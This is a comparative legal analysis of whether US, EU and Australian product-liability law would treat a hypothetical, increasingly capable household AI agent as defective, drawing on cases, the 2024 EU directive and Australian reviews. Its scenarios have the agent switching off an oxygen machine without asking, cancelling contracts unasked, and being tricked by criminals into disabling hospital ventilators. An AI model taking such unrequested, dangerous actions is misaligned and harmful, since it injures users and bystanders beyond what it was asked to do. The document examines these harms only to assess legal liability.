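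Courts might not accept that a developer intends perfect safety. If a developer designs a filter to catch 99.5% of attacks, it works as intended even though it misses one in 200. Airbag engineers also want passengers to be safe, but nobody treats that wish as the airbag's specification. Section 3 permits jurors to infer a defect but doesn't require them to.

Still, Geistfeld is right that AI differs from an airbag. An investigator can check an airbag against its list of triggers, but much of a model's behaviour comes from training, so there may be no detailed plan to check it against, only the goal. And if courts let developers define success as a percentage, a developer could set a low target so that fewer failures count as malfunctions.

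Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of Section 402A, which concerned products that malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. A court would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. An accident alone would not prove a malfunction, because warned consumers don't expect the measure to eliminate all risk.

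Suppose the maker of Version 3 warns that the agent will wrongly switch off a medical device in about one home in 100,000 each year. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the agent is far more dangerous than the family had reason to expect, and the grandfather should win. But he knows only about his own accident, and his lawyers would need the maker's records to find out the true rate. He would then lose much of the advantage of a rule that lets a plaintiff prove a defect from the accident alone.

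A warning does even less for the hospital patient, who never received one. A court could judge the patient's claim by what the agent's users expect, but their willingness to accept a risk is a poor reason to impose it on someone else. If the court used the patient's expectations instead, the patient might have expected complete safety, and the perfection tax would return. The court could also use the general public's expectations, but then a warning to customers would matter much less. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's supreme court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect a product.

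Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule that would suit the patient better. A court could find a malfunction when a model violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by third parties, or when it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it. Breaking into a hospital's network seems to meet both descriptions. Ramakrishnan proposes the rule for negligence law, where it would get the family's claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The maker could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

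### Products too dangerous to sell

A plaintiff can also win without an alternative design under the Restatement (Third)'s exception for extremely dangerous products with negligible social value. Comment e to Section 2 calls such designs manifestly unreasonable and gives the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. A water gun would be an obvious alternative, but the maker could object that its buyers want realism. If the court agrees that only hard pellets are realistic enough, no alternative is left. The court can still find the toy defective if no reasonable person who knew the facts would let a child use it.

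Comment d keeps this exception narrow by requiring an alternative design even from plaintiffs who argue that a common product, such as alcohol, firearms or above-ground swimming pools, is too dangerous to sell at all.

The mention of swimming pools is a rejection of the Supreme Court of New Jersey's approach in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983). Gary O'Brien dived into a backyard pool that held about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the slippery vinyl bottom, and he hit his head. His own expert knew of no above-ground pool with a different lining. The court held that a jury could still find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness. It contrasted essential products with luxuries, and said that some products are so dangerous and of so little use that their makers should pay for the harm, even if no safer design was possible.

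One judge thought an adequate warning should protect the manufacturer when no safer design is known. The majority replied that manufacturers could then escape liability just by adding warnings, however many people their products killed. Geistfeld's test faces the same objection if courts accept warnings as adequate too easily.

New Jersey's legislature soon restricted *O'Brien*. A history from the New Jersey Courts describes a growing feeling by the mid-1980s that large awards were unfair to manufacturers and would hold back design and production. Since 1987, makers have had a complete defence if they prove that no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. The defence doesn't apply to egregiously unsafe products with little or no usefulness if ordinary users can't be expected to know the risks or if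 the product threatens serious injury to other people.

Maryland's legislature reacted similarly to a decision about guns. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), the state's highest court held that makers of cheap, easily concealed handguns could be strictly liable when criminals shot people with them. In 1988 the legislature abolished that liability and set up a board to decide which handguns could be sold in the state. The ventilator case raises a similar issue, because criminals used a working product to harm a stranger.

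Version 3 is far from meeting the standard in comment e. It threatens people who never bought it, but its value is 25 times its expected harm. A much more dangerous version could also avoid liability under that standard. At the growth rates assumed earlier, Version 8 would be worth about $15.6 million per user per year and do $20 million of harm. Under *O'Brien*, a jury could find it defective because its risks outweigh its usefulness. Under comment e or New Jersey's exception, the claim would probably fail because a product worth that much is far from useless.

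The patient's family probably couldn't make comment e more useful by defining the product more narrowly, as a household agent that can break into computer networks. Families have little use for that skill, much as children have little need for hard pellets. But if the maker could remove the skill without harming the rest of the agent, the family already has an alternative design and doesn't need comment e. If the skill can't be separated from the abilities that make the agent valuable, a court is unlikely to find that the agent has negligible social value.

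## The European test: the safety people are entitled to expect

In Europe, an injured person can prove a defect without proposing a safer design. Under Article 7(1) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires.

The word "entitled" means that a court must judge what safety people should be able to expect, not just find out what they do expect. In recital 30, the European Union explains that the standard is objective and depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, not on any particular person's expectations. A family's complete trust in the household agent, or lack of it, therefore doesn't change the standard. This also helps bystanders. If criminals use Version 3 to stop a hospital's ventilators, American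 courts may have to decide whether a buyer's expectations or a stranger's should count. In Europe, the same standard applies to the patient and the buyer because both are members of the public.

The test concerns safety, not usefulness. If Version 3 keeps choosing an expensive electricity tariff, it is a poor product but not a defective one. The European Law Institute connects this to the kinds of loss the directive covers, arguing that claims for pure economic loss would soon follow if a lack of usefulness counted as a defect.

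Under this test, nobody can say in advance how much safety the public is entitled to. The institute values the test's flexibility but expects it to give unpredictable results in most software cases. The Court of Justice can interpret Article 7, but national courts apply it to the facts, so a Finnish court and an Italian court could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

### The circumstances a court must consider

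Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including nine in particular:

- the product's presentation and characteristics, such as its design and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale
- the foreseeable effect on it of other products that people are likely to use with it
- the time when it went on the market or left the manufacturer's control
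- relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- recalls and other safety interventions
- the specific needs of its intended users
- any failure to prevent damage, if preventing damage is the product's very purpose

The range of foreseeable uses grows as a system becomes more capable. Nobody asks Version 1 to look after the heating, because it can't, but families will ask Version 3 to do almost anything that involves a screen, so its maker has to make many more uses safe. Under Recital 31, foreseeable use also includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A tired parent who approves a payment without reading it is probably using the agent in a foreseeable way.

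The test is harder to apply to crime. If criminals trick a family's agent into attacking the hospital, the patient's relatives can argue that the agent was too easy to trick. Under Recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and under Article 13 the criminals' part in the harm does not reduce the maker's liability. If the criminals instead buy their own subscription and ask the agent to break in, the agent does what its user wants, and the relatives have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect a refusal. That expectation seems fair for a product sold to run errands, but Article 7 does not settle the question.

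The factor on learning covers products that change after sale. Suppose a family never complains when Version 3 switches things off, and it gradually learns to switch off more, until it switches off the grandfather's oxygen machine. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Read literally, this comes close to liability for any unexpected harm. But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles, and under Article 7(2) learning is one circumstance among several. The European Law Institute more cautiously suggests that a potentially hazardous ability to learn could itself count as a defect. If the model already had a dangerous skill at the time of sale and nobody had noticed, the skill is one of the product's characteristics, and this factor is not needed.

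Other products matter because an agent acts through them. The oxygen machine might signal that it is idle whenever it runs on its battery, and the agent might rely on that signal. A court can then ask whether the agent should have been able to handle misleading signals from the devices in an ordinary home. A maker has to anticipate more such signals when its agent can control more devices.

The needs of intended users can raise the standard above what an average adult requires. The institute mentions children and elderly people, and expects this factor to be important for software intended for minors. A maker that advertises its agent as help for frail parents will struggle to defend itself by arguing that a healthy 30-year-old would have noticed the silent oxygen machine.

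The last factor on the list, about products meant to prevent damage, was written with devices like smoke alarms in mind. A household agent has other purposes, but a separate program that blocks fraudulent payments might qualify. Its maker could then face something like Geistfeld's "perfection tax", because the program would fail to fulfil its purpose every time a fraud got through. The effect should be milder than Geistfeld fears, since the court only has to take the failure into account.

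### Warnings and better products

Under recital 31, warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Under Geistfeld's proposal, an accurate warning about how often Version 3 switches off medical devices could defeat the grandfather's claim. In Europe he could still win if the public is entitled to expect an agent not to switch off oxygen machines.

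Warnings still have some effect, because a product's instructions are part of its presentation. The European Law Institute thinks the directive does not fully settle how much warnings count. A clear instruction not to connect the agent to medical equipment might persuade a court that this use was not reasonably foreseeable. That argument would be less convincing if the agent found the equipment on the home network and connected to it without asking.

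Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one, including an update or upgrade, is already available or comes out later. Otherwise developers would be admitting that their previous AI model was defective each time they released a better one, which they do every few months. But the words "sole reason" still allow a court to consider the better product as evidence. If four competing AI agents all ask before switching off medical devices, a court may conclude that the public is entitled to expect the same of a fifth.

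### Safety that the law requires

Under a provision added by the 2024 directive, a product can also be defective because it lacks the safety that legislation requires. This could make duties in the EU's AI Act part of the test. The Act, a 2024 regulation, sets rules for AI systems according to their use and, for the most powerful models, their capability. Its duties start at different times, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems.

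| Duty under the AI Act | Start date in the 2024 text | Latest date in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some practices, such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 |
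| High-risk AI in products that already need safety approval | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The first three groups of duties have taken effect. An injured person relying on the high-risk rules would have to show that the duty already bound the maker, because the law does not require the safety a duty calls for until that duty applies.

The bans could matter most in the chatbot cases. The Act forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age, in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. If a companion chatbot did this to a lonely teenager, the breach would be strong evidence that the chatbot lacked the safety the law requires.

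Version 3 would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, however dangerous it is. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure, but not running a family's errands. The model inside the agent could still be subject to the Act's extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines these models mainly by their capabilities, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or tampering.

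Here legal duties do increase with capability, but it is less certain that breaking them makes the household agent defective. The duties fall on the model's provider, who may not be the company that sells the agent, and they mostly concern what the provider does, such as testing, rather than how safe the finished product has to be. A provider could skip a test and still release a safe model. The European Law Institute mentions that an injured person might instead sue a company for negligence because it failed to comply with the AI Act.

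A company that follows every rule in the AI Act can still sell a defective agent, because the agent may be less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Compliance is a defence only if the maker proves that obeying the law caused the defect.

### Pacemakers and the potential for damage

The best authority for demanding more safety from more dangerous products is *Boston Scientific*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2015. A manufacturer found that a seal in some of its pacemakers could deteriorate and let the battery run down early, so the device might stop without warning. It advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers and supplied new ones for free. It also found that a magnetic switch in some of its implanted defibrillators could stick and prevent them from treating a dangerous heart rhythm. German health insurers paid for operations to replace devices of both kinds and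 sued to get the money back. Nobody had shown that the removed devices were themselves faulty.

The court held that patients were entitled to expect particularly high safety, because of what the devices do and how vulnerable their users are. It traced the lack of safety to the devices' "abnormal potential for damage". If devices in the same production series had a potential defect, a court could treat each of them as defective without proof that it would have failed. Compensation for personal injury also covered the cost of a necessary replacement operation. For the defibrillators, the German court still had to decide whether an operation was necessary or doctors could have switched off the magnetic function instead.

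Recital 30 of the new directive states the court's reasoning more broadly. Under it, products with an especially high risk of causing damage, such as life-sustaining medical devices, "give rise to particularly high safety expectations". An injured person could argue that a highly capable AI agent is also such a product. The public may expect more safety from an agent that could do more damage.

The argument has a good basis, but a family can turn off a household agent that starts to go wrong, whereas a patient can't take out a pacemaker. This difference is smaller for the grandfather, who depends on an oxygen machine that the agent controls, and it disappears for the hospital patient. "Abnormal" is also ambiguous. It could mean that heart implants are unusually dangerous when they fail, or that these implants were more likely to fail than others. Only the first meaning implies that expected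 safety rises with capability.

Even on that meaning, the public might accept more total harm from a more powerful product. A car can do far more damage than a bicycle, so people are entitled to expect better brakes on it, but they tolerate more deaths from cars because cars are so useful. *Boston Scientific* supports a lower rate of failure when each failure does more harm, but it does not establish how much lower the rate must be.

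In the household agent example, Version 2 does $20 of expected harm per user each year and Version 3 does $200. If a court allowed every version the same $20, Version 3 would have to cut its expected harm to a tenth. Suppose half of that $20 were allotted to the attack on a payment system. The expected harm from the attack would have to drop from $150 per user to $10, so its probability would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 15,000. If a court instead let the permitted harm grow in proportion to value, Version 3 would be allowed five times as much as Version 2, or $100, and would still have to halve its expected harm. Neither Article 7 nor *Boston Scientific* contains such a figure, so a court would have to find its own way to set the limit.

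*Boston Scientific* also allowed a claim before the feared accident happened, which is attractive for disasters that may happen only once. But the injury in that claim was the surgery to replace the device. If a maker discovers that Version 3 can be used to attack a payment system, it can switch off the dangerous function remotely, without causing an injury that anyone could claim for.

### The dispute over weighing risks and benefits

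European courts disagree about whether they may excuse a danger because it would be expensive or impossible to remove. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allows it. In a 2009 case, a driver steered onto the edge of the road and hit potholes, and the car's side airbags went off although there had been no collision. The driver claimed that the airbags had injured an artery in his neck and caused a stroke. The court held that the standard of safety under Germany's product liability law is the same as the one it uses in negligence cases, and that it requires two steps:

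1. The manufacturer must adopt a safer design if one was technically possible when the car went on sale and was reasonable in the circumstances.
2. If nobody could have avoided the danger, the court weighs the kind, size and likelihood of the risks against the product's benefits, to decide whether the manufacturer could sell it at all.

A manufacturer that is allowed to sell the product must still warn about the remaining danger. The court sent the airbag case back for further findings. It kept to this approach in a 2023 case about a hip implant.

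An English judge took the opposite view in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under the British law that implemented the 1985 directive. More than 100 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The blood authorities argued that the public could expect only the precautions that were reasonably possible. Mr Justice Burton held that people were entitled to expect clean blood even though the authorities could not have avoided the infections, because the public had not been told of the risk and had not accepted it.

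Burton argued mainly that the directive's purpose was to impose liability without fault, which would mean little if a producer could escape by showing that it had done everything possible. He also pointed out that the directive has a separate defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, which would be of little use if unavoidable dangers were never defects. Supporters of weighing can reply that this defence concerns unknown dangers, while weighing mostly concerns known dangers that cost too much to remove.

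In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another English judge, Mr Justice Hickinbottom, moved closer to the German position. The steel stem of a patient's artificial hip had broken about three years after the operation. The judge reasoned that safety is always relative because no medical product is free of risk, so a court could consider the product's benefits and how easily its maker could have reduced the risk. He rejected the claim. A third English judge largely followed his approach in 2018, in litigation over metal hips.

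The two sides also read Article 7 differently. "All circumstances" is broad enough to include costs and benefits, and it is hard to say what anyone is entitled to expect of an airbag without knowing what airbags can do. But none of the nine listed circumstances mentions cost. In *Boston Scientific*, the Court of Justice did not weigh the great benefits of pacemakers against their risks, though this doesn't settle the question because the Court was not asked whether a court may do so.

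The European Law Institute suggests that Article 7 may not require a court to examine whether the developer could have written the software differently, though it considers the question open until the Court of Justice answers it. On this reading, a product is defective if it poses a risk that the public can reasonably expect it not to pose. But the institute urges caution, because software errors are common and largely unavoidable, and the public is not entitled to absolute safety. National parliaments can't easily settle the question, since Article 3 forbids them to make the law stricter or more lenient than the directive.

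### Version 3 under both readings

If courts weigh risks and benefits, Version 3 probably passes, as it does under the American reasonable-alternative-design test, because the added safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents. The German court's second step doesn't change the result, because the agent's value far exceeds its expected harm. The grandfather and the hospital patient would both lose their cases unless they could think of a better safeguard.

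The second step does matter for later versions. American courts rarely condemn a whole kind of product, but under the German approach a court must consider doing so when no safer design is available. A German court could find Version 8 defective because its harm outweighs its benefits, without comparing it with Version 7 or deciding whether the two are the same product.

If courts ask only what the public is entitled to expect, the cost of the safeguard is irrelevant. The grandfather then has a strong case, because most people would say that an agent sold to run a home must not cut off somebody's oxygen, even if the maker could not have prevented it at a reasonable price. The patient's family can make a similar argument about an errand-running agent that disables a hospital.

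| Claim | If courts weigh risks and benefits | If courts look only at expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 cancels the heating contract and a pipe bursts | Defect, because an $8 safeguard prevents $10 of harm | Probably a defect |
| Version 3 switches off the oxygen machine | Probably no defect | Probably a defect |
| Criminals trick Version 3 into stopping the ventilators | Probably no defect | Arguably a defect |

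The maker's best answer on the expectations reading is that Version 3 differs from infected blood. Burton treated the infected bags as departures from the normal product, like the cracked bottle, and most of the bags were clean. Every copy of Version 3 is the same, including the one that hurt the grandfather, so a court might be less willing to ignore how hard it is to make the product safer. The grandfather could reply that this distinction makes no sense for software that behaves well in 99,999 homes and dangerously in one, because his position is the same as that of a patient who received an infected bag.

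A court could also compare Version 3 with whatever it replaces. In *Hastings v Finsbury* (2022), a Scottish case that reached the UK Supreme Court, both sides accepted that patients could expect a new type of metal hip to be no less safe than the existing hips it would replace. The patient lost because the statistics did not show that the new hip was worse. This comparison makes sense for an agent's routine mistakes. If families who manage their own affairs lose $80 a year through carelessness, an agent that causes $50 of routine harm is an improvement. But the comparison does not help the maker with the other $150, because a family that does its own banking could not accidentally help criminals attack a national payment system.

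The choice between the readings can also affect whether the maker sells the agent. Under the stricter reading, even if every victim recovered in full, the maker of Version 3 would keep selling it without the safeguard, because paying $50 in compensation is cheaper than spending $60. There the stricter reading mainly changes who bears the loss, which is what matters to the hospital patient's family. For Version 8 it could change the decision to sell, since the compensation would exceed what the agent is worth to its users. In practice the incentive is much weaker, because the directive excludes pure economic loss and a disaster could cost more than the maker owns.

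### Where and when the new directive applies

A directive tells national governments what their laws must achieve. The new rules don't apply directly, so each country has to write them into its own law, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). The deadline is 9 December 2026. At least four of the 27 member states had adopted their laws by early December. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

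Other countries were well behind. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament by that date (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In late summer, Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

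In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must interpret the existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay. The basic test would be the same, but the 1985 directive's list of circumstances includes only presentation, expected use and the time of sale. It doesn't cover learning or connected products.

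The old rules also continue for products that went on the market or into service before 9 December 2026. The original text of the new directive covered products marketed "after 9 December", which left those marketed on that day under neither directive. The European Union corrected the date in May 2026. The two sets of rules will both apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

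Great Britain keeps its 1987 act, while Northern Ireland has to adopt the new directive (Mondaq, *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, 2026). The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has acknowledged uncertainty about what courts should consider when they assess a defect. Its paper *Product liability* proposes a more structured test and invites comments until 14 January 2027.

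Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after the cut-off may bring an older product under the new directive. Suppose a family subscribes to Version 1 of an AI agent in November 2026, and in January the maker upgrades it to Version 2, which can pay bills and could therefore empty their bank account. Because the upgrade creates a new danger, it probably counts as substantial if the maker did not foresee the change in its original risk assessment. If the maker did foresee it, the maker could argue that the 1985 rules still apply to the family's product.

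## The Australian test: safety defects

The Australian test uses nearly the same words as the European one. Under section 9(1) of the Australian Consumer Law, goods have a safety defect if their safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". But Australian courts give more weight to warnings, so the maker of an AI agent may be able to avoid liability by warning of a danger instead of removing it.

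### Section 9 and its list of circumstances

Section 9(2) requires courts to consider all relevant circumstances, including six in particular:

- how the maker markets the goods, and for what purposes
- their packaging
- any mark on them, such as a safety certification
- instructions and warnings
- what one might reasonably expect people to do with them
- the time when the manufacturer supplied them

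The EU's new list also includes learning after sale, connected products and the needs of intended users. An Australian court can still consider these factors because the Australian list is open-ended.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Ethicon Sàrl v Gill* (2021), a judgment about surgical implants, explains the test in detail. As in Europe, the standard is objective and depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect. Goods do not have to be free from risk. The judges also quoted the official explanation of the original 1992 law, under which consumers are entitled to a high degree of safety from goods marketed as simple and safe. That could matter for AI agents, because a more capable agent is often simpler to use. A family has to read and send every message that Version 1 of the household agent drafts, but Version 3 can run the home while they sleep.

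Under section 9(3), a court must not infer a defect only because somebody later supplied safer goods of the same kind. If the maker releases a Version 4 that always asks before switching off a device, this alone does not make Version 3 defective. The equivalent European rule also covers better products already on sale, but section 9(3) does not mention those, so a family injured by Version 3 could point to Version 2 as an earlier, safer product. The maker could reply, as it might in an American court, that Version 2 is a different product.

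Under section 9(4), a court must not infer a defect only because the goods met a compulsory national safety standard that was not the safest possible, given the knowledge of the time. Suppose that when agents could only pay bills, the government required them to ask before spending more than $1,000. Version 3 could meet that standard and still switch off a grandfather's oxygen machine. He could not win just by showing that experts already knew of a better standard, but he could use other evidence that the agent was unsafe.

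### How a safety defect becomes a claim

Sections 138 to 141 give people a right to compensation when a safety defect causes certain kinds of harm.

| Section | Loss covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 138 | An injured person's own loss | The grandfather's brain damage |
| 139 | Another person's loss from an injury or death | A child who depended on a patient who died |
| 140 | Damage to other household goods | Furniture ruined by a burst pipe |
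| 141 | Damage to private land or buildings | The house itself |

The claimant must show that the manufacturer supplied the goods in the course of business, that they had a safety defect, and that the defect caused the loss. The claimant need not prove negligence, though the manufacturer may have a defence under section 142.

### How courts have applied the test

In *Glendale Chemical* (1998), caustic soda injured a man who had used it with hot water to clear a drain. The Federal Court found a defect because the label, though it described some of the chemical's dangers, did not warn against using it with hot water. Nguyen cites the case for the rules that safety depends on the expectations of the public at large and that the injured person need not be the buyer.

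The danger in *Merck v Peterson* (2011) was much rarer. In one trial of the arthritis drug Vioxx, 21 people taking the drug had heart attacks, compared with nine taking a placebo. The rates were 0.69 and 0.27 heart attacks per 100 patient-years of treatment. The court agreed with the trial judge that Vioxx was defective because it increased some people's risk of a heart attack and carried no warning of this. In *Ethicon*, the Federal Court of Australia drew a more general rule from the case, that the chance of harm need not be high and that how high it must be can depend on how serious the harm would be. An agent whose failures become rarer but more damaging with each version could therefore still be defective.

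Peterson himself lost. The Federal Court of Australia found that his age, blood pressure, weight, smoking history and other risk factors put him in a group in which one in four people would have a heart attack within five years. Doctors on his side thought Vioxx had roughly doubled his risk. Across a population, a doubled risk means a 50% chance that the drug contributed to any one heart attack, and Peterson had several other likely causes. The court also accepted Merck's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when he took the drug. In 2012, Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Mondaq's *High Court ends Australian Vioxx litigation*.

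*Ethicon* concerned nine mesh implants for incontinence and pelvic organ prolapse. Three women who had suffered complications together won about A$2.6 million. The court accepted that the implants had worked for many women, perhaps most, but found all nine defective. They could cause severe and lasting pain, and the warnings were inadequate. The conditions they treated were not life-threatening, surgeons could operate without mesh, and nobody had proved that the implants were safer or more effective than the other treatments. The court therefore considered the implants' benefits, but it compared the implants with other treatments a patient could choose, not with a better design of mesh.

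The makers argued that surgeons already knew the risks. The court held that manufacturers cannot rely on their own opinion of what doctors know. They must give doctors enough information for a "balanced, cautious and informed judgment", and patients enough for an informed choice.

Technical standards can make a defect much easier to identify. Ethicon's implants carried the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European requirements, but the company had not done all the clinical evaluation the mark requires. Nguyen explains that the court treated this failure as evidence of a defect, but not as conclusive evidence. In *Bamber v Hartman Pacific* (2018), the New South Wales Court of Appeal accepted that a ladder's failure to meet the Australian Standard was compelling evidence of a safety defect.

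### Versions 1 to 3 of the household agent

An Australian court might classify the agent as a service, in which case section 9 would not apply. If the court treats it as goods, the result depends on the version and the accident.

Suppose Version 1 enters a hospital appointment on the wrong day, and the patient's condition gets worse. This is probably not a safety defect, because most people know that calendars contain mistakes, and the patient can check the hospital's letter. It might be one if the mistake happened unusually often or the maker had advertised the agent for managing medical care.

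Version 2 is probably defective if it cancels the family's heating contract without asking and a pipe bursts, because people are entitled to expect an agent not to cut off their heating by mistake. The family does not have to show that a confirmation step would be worth its cost. The maker would have a better defence if Version 2 gave families a clear list of planned cancellations and told them to check it.

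The grandfather has a strong claim when Version 3 switches off his oxygen machine. *Merck* suggests that the maker could not defend itself by saying this happens in very few homes, because the harm is so serious. If criminals trick Version 3 into stopping a hospital's ventilators, a patient's family would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect an agent sold for errands to resist a skilled attacker. No Australian case on defects in the *Ethicon* line concerned deliberate misuse of this kind.

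Version 3's largest danger is an attack on a national payment system, which would mostly cause pure economic loss. Sections 138 to 141 do not cover that kind of loss, so a court could find Version 3 defective because of this danger and most victims would still receive no compensation under those sections.

### Judging an agent without a standard

A new kind of agent is unlikely to have a detailed technical standard like the one for ladders. Australia has a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, published in 2024, but its guidance is general. Guardrail 6, for example, covers telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, which does not help a court decide how often an agent may safely cancel the wrong contract. The standard would matter more if the maker falsely advertised that its agent complied, because its position would then be much like Ethicon's with its CE mark.

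Industry standards may help in some cases. Nguyen points out that Australia already has rules for emergency braking in cars and for software that counts as a medical device. But Version 3 isn't designed for any one industry, and it can affect a medical device, a bank account and a heating system on the same day. Even regulated industries have gaps. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the state had no specific requirements for testing such cars with a human operator on board.

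A court could instead compare the agent with rival agents or with other ways of doing the same job, as the court in *Ethicon* compared mesh with other surgery. The result could differ from task to task. An agent that forgets fewer bills than most families do looks reasonably safe at paying them. It looks much less safe at saving electricity if it switches off an oxygen machine to cut the bill, which hardly any family would do. As under the European test, such comparisons help little with dangers that only the newest agents create.

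### Whether a frank warning would defeat the claim

Suppose the maker of Version 3 tells customers plainly that the agent may switch off medical devices and that criminals may be able to trick it. Under *Ethicon*, a risky product may have no defect if the manufacturer gives appropriate warnings. Mallesons' *Appeal in Ethicon pelvic mesh class action*, a law firm commentary, concludes that even a product that carries a serious risk of harm can stay on the market, and be a "product of choice", if its maker warns people properly.

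This could remove the incentive to add a worthwhile safeguard. The maker of Version 2 can add a confirmation step for $8 per user, which would prevent $10 of harm. If a warning costs almost nothing and defeats the same claims, the maker saves nearly all of the $8 and families bear the $10. Nguyen gives the real example of self-driving cars, which one study found had 5.25 times the accident risk of human-driven cars at dawn or dusk, and nearly twice the risk when turning. Makers could disclose this danger instead of fixing it, and if everybody knows about it, a court might decide that passengers are not entitled to expect anything better.

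A warning may not be enough, however, because a court must consider other circumstances, including marketing. The trial judge in *Ethicon* said that a maker must also not promise more safety than its product can deliver. A small-print warning about medical devices is hard to reconcile with an advertisement that shows a family asleep while Version 3 runs their home.

The Australian cases that give the most weight to warnings are also about medicine, where a doctor can explain the risks and help the patient choose. A household agent usually comes with no such adviser. Nguyen doubts that ordinary people will understand warnings about AI, which tend to be technical documents or disclaimers. A family could more easily act on a warning such as "Do not connect this agent to medical equipment" than on a statement that the agent makes rare errors with connected devices, which doesn't explain how to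 avoid the danger. The grandfather's claim would be much weaker if the family ignored the first kind of warning.

A warning to customers should be a weaker defence against the hospital patient's claim, because the patient never saw it. But *Ethicon* was about people who received the product themselves, so it does not settle what a maker must tell people who did not, or whether warning its customers is enough. European law is clearer, since a warning there cannot make an otherwise defective product non-defective.

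### The Treasury's review

The Australian Treasury concluded in October 2025 that the consumer law, together with other laws, is "broadly capable of adapting" to AI. It based this on written submissions and two meetings with interested groups, most of which supported the current law. It found that the law's general principles were a strength because they apply to any technology, and it saw no need at that stage for a compulsory safety standard for AI products. The National AI Plan of December 2025 likewise relies mainly on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that the government had proposed in 2024.

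The Treasury's conclusion is more convincing for the consumer law as a whole than for section 9. The wider law includes powers to act before anybody is hurt. For example, a minister can order a recall of goods that may injure someone, even if the danger is not imminent. That could be useful against Version 3, whose worst accident might happen only once. But the Treasury expects compulsory recalls to be practical only for the most serious cases, because they take a lot of resources. It says the level of safety expected under section 9 varies from case to case and is for the courts to decide, which leaves open how a court should set that level for an AI agent.

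### Nguyen's combined test

Nguyen thinks courts have too little guidance. People may have no idea how safe a complex AI system should be, or they may expect too much because of hype, like the Tesla drivers who trusted the car and stopped paying attention. Nguyen accepts that courts need not follow people's actual expectations, but argues that judges without a technical standard may fall back on their own impressions, so similar cases could end differently. Nguyen doesn't expect the problem to disappear as AI becomes familiar, because users still won't be able to see how it makes decisions.

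This is a bigger problem for the hospital patient's claim than for the grandfather's, as it is under the Californian consumer expectations test, because people can know that an agent should not cut off someone's oxygen without understanding neural networks.

Nguyen proposes dividing the cases between two tests:

- Courts would use safety expectations for simple designs and for AI systems with clear technical or legal standards.
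- They would use the risk-utility test for complex designs without clear standards, and for simple designs whose dangers are obvious.

The risk-utility test would compare the product with a specific alternative design, as most American courts do. One objection is that this brings negligence into strict liability. Nguyen replies that any test of defect involves some judgement about reasonable safety. *Ethicon* partly supports that reply, because the court considered the implants' benefits and alternatives. But the women did not have to show that a safer mesh was worth its cost.

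The table compares the current test with Nguyen's proposal, assuming that no clear standard exists and that courts treat the agent as a complex design.

| Accident | Section 9, no warning | Section 9, clear warning | Nguyen's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 cancels the heating | Probably a defect | Doubtful | Defect |
| Version 3 switches off the oxygen machine | Probably a defect | Doubtful | Probably no defect |
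| Criminals trick Version 3 into stopping the ventilators | Arguably a defect | Arguably a defect | Probably no defect |

The proposal would improve the law for Version 2. A warning might defeat the family's claim under section 9, but an $8 safeguard would still prevent $10 of harm, unless the warning itself prevented much of that harm. For Version 3, the proposal would lead to the same result as American law. The added safeguard costs $60 and prevents $50 of harm, so the maker could leave it out, and two people with arguable claims under section 9 would probably lose.

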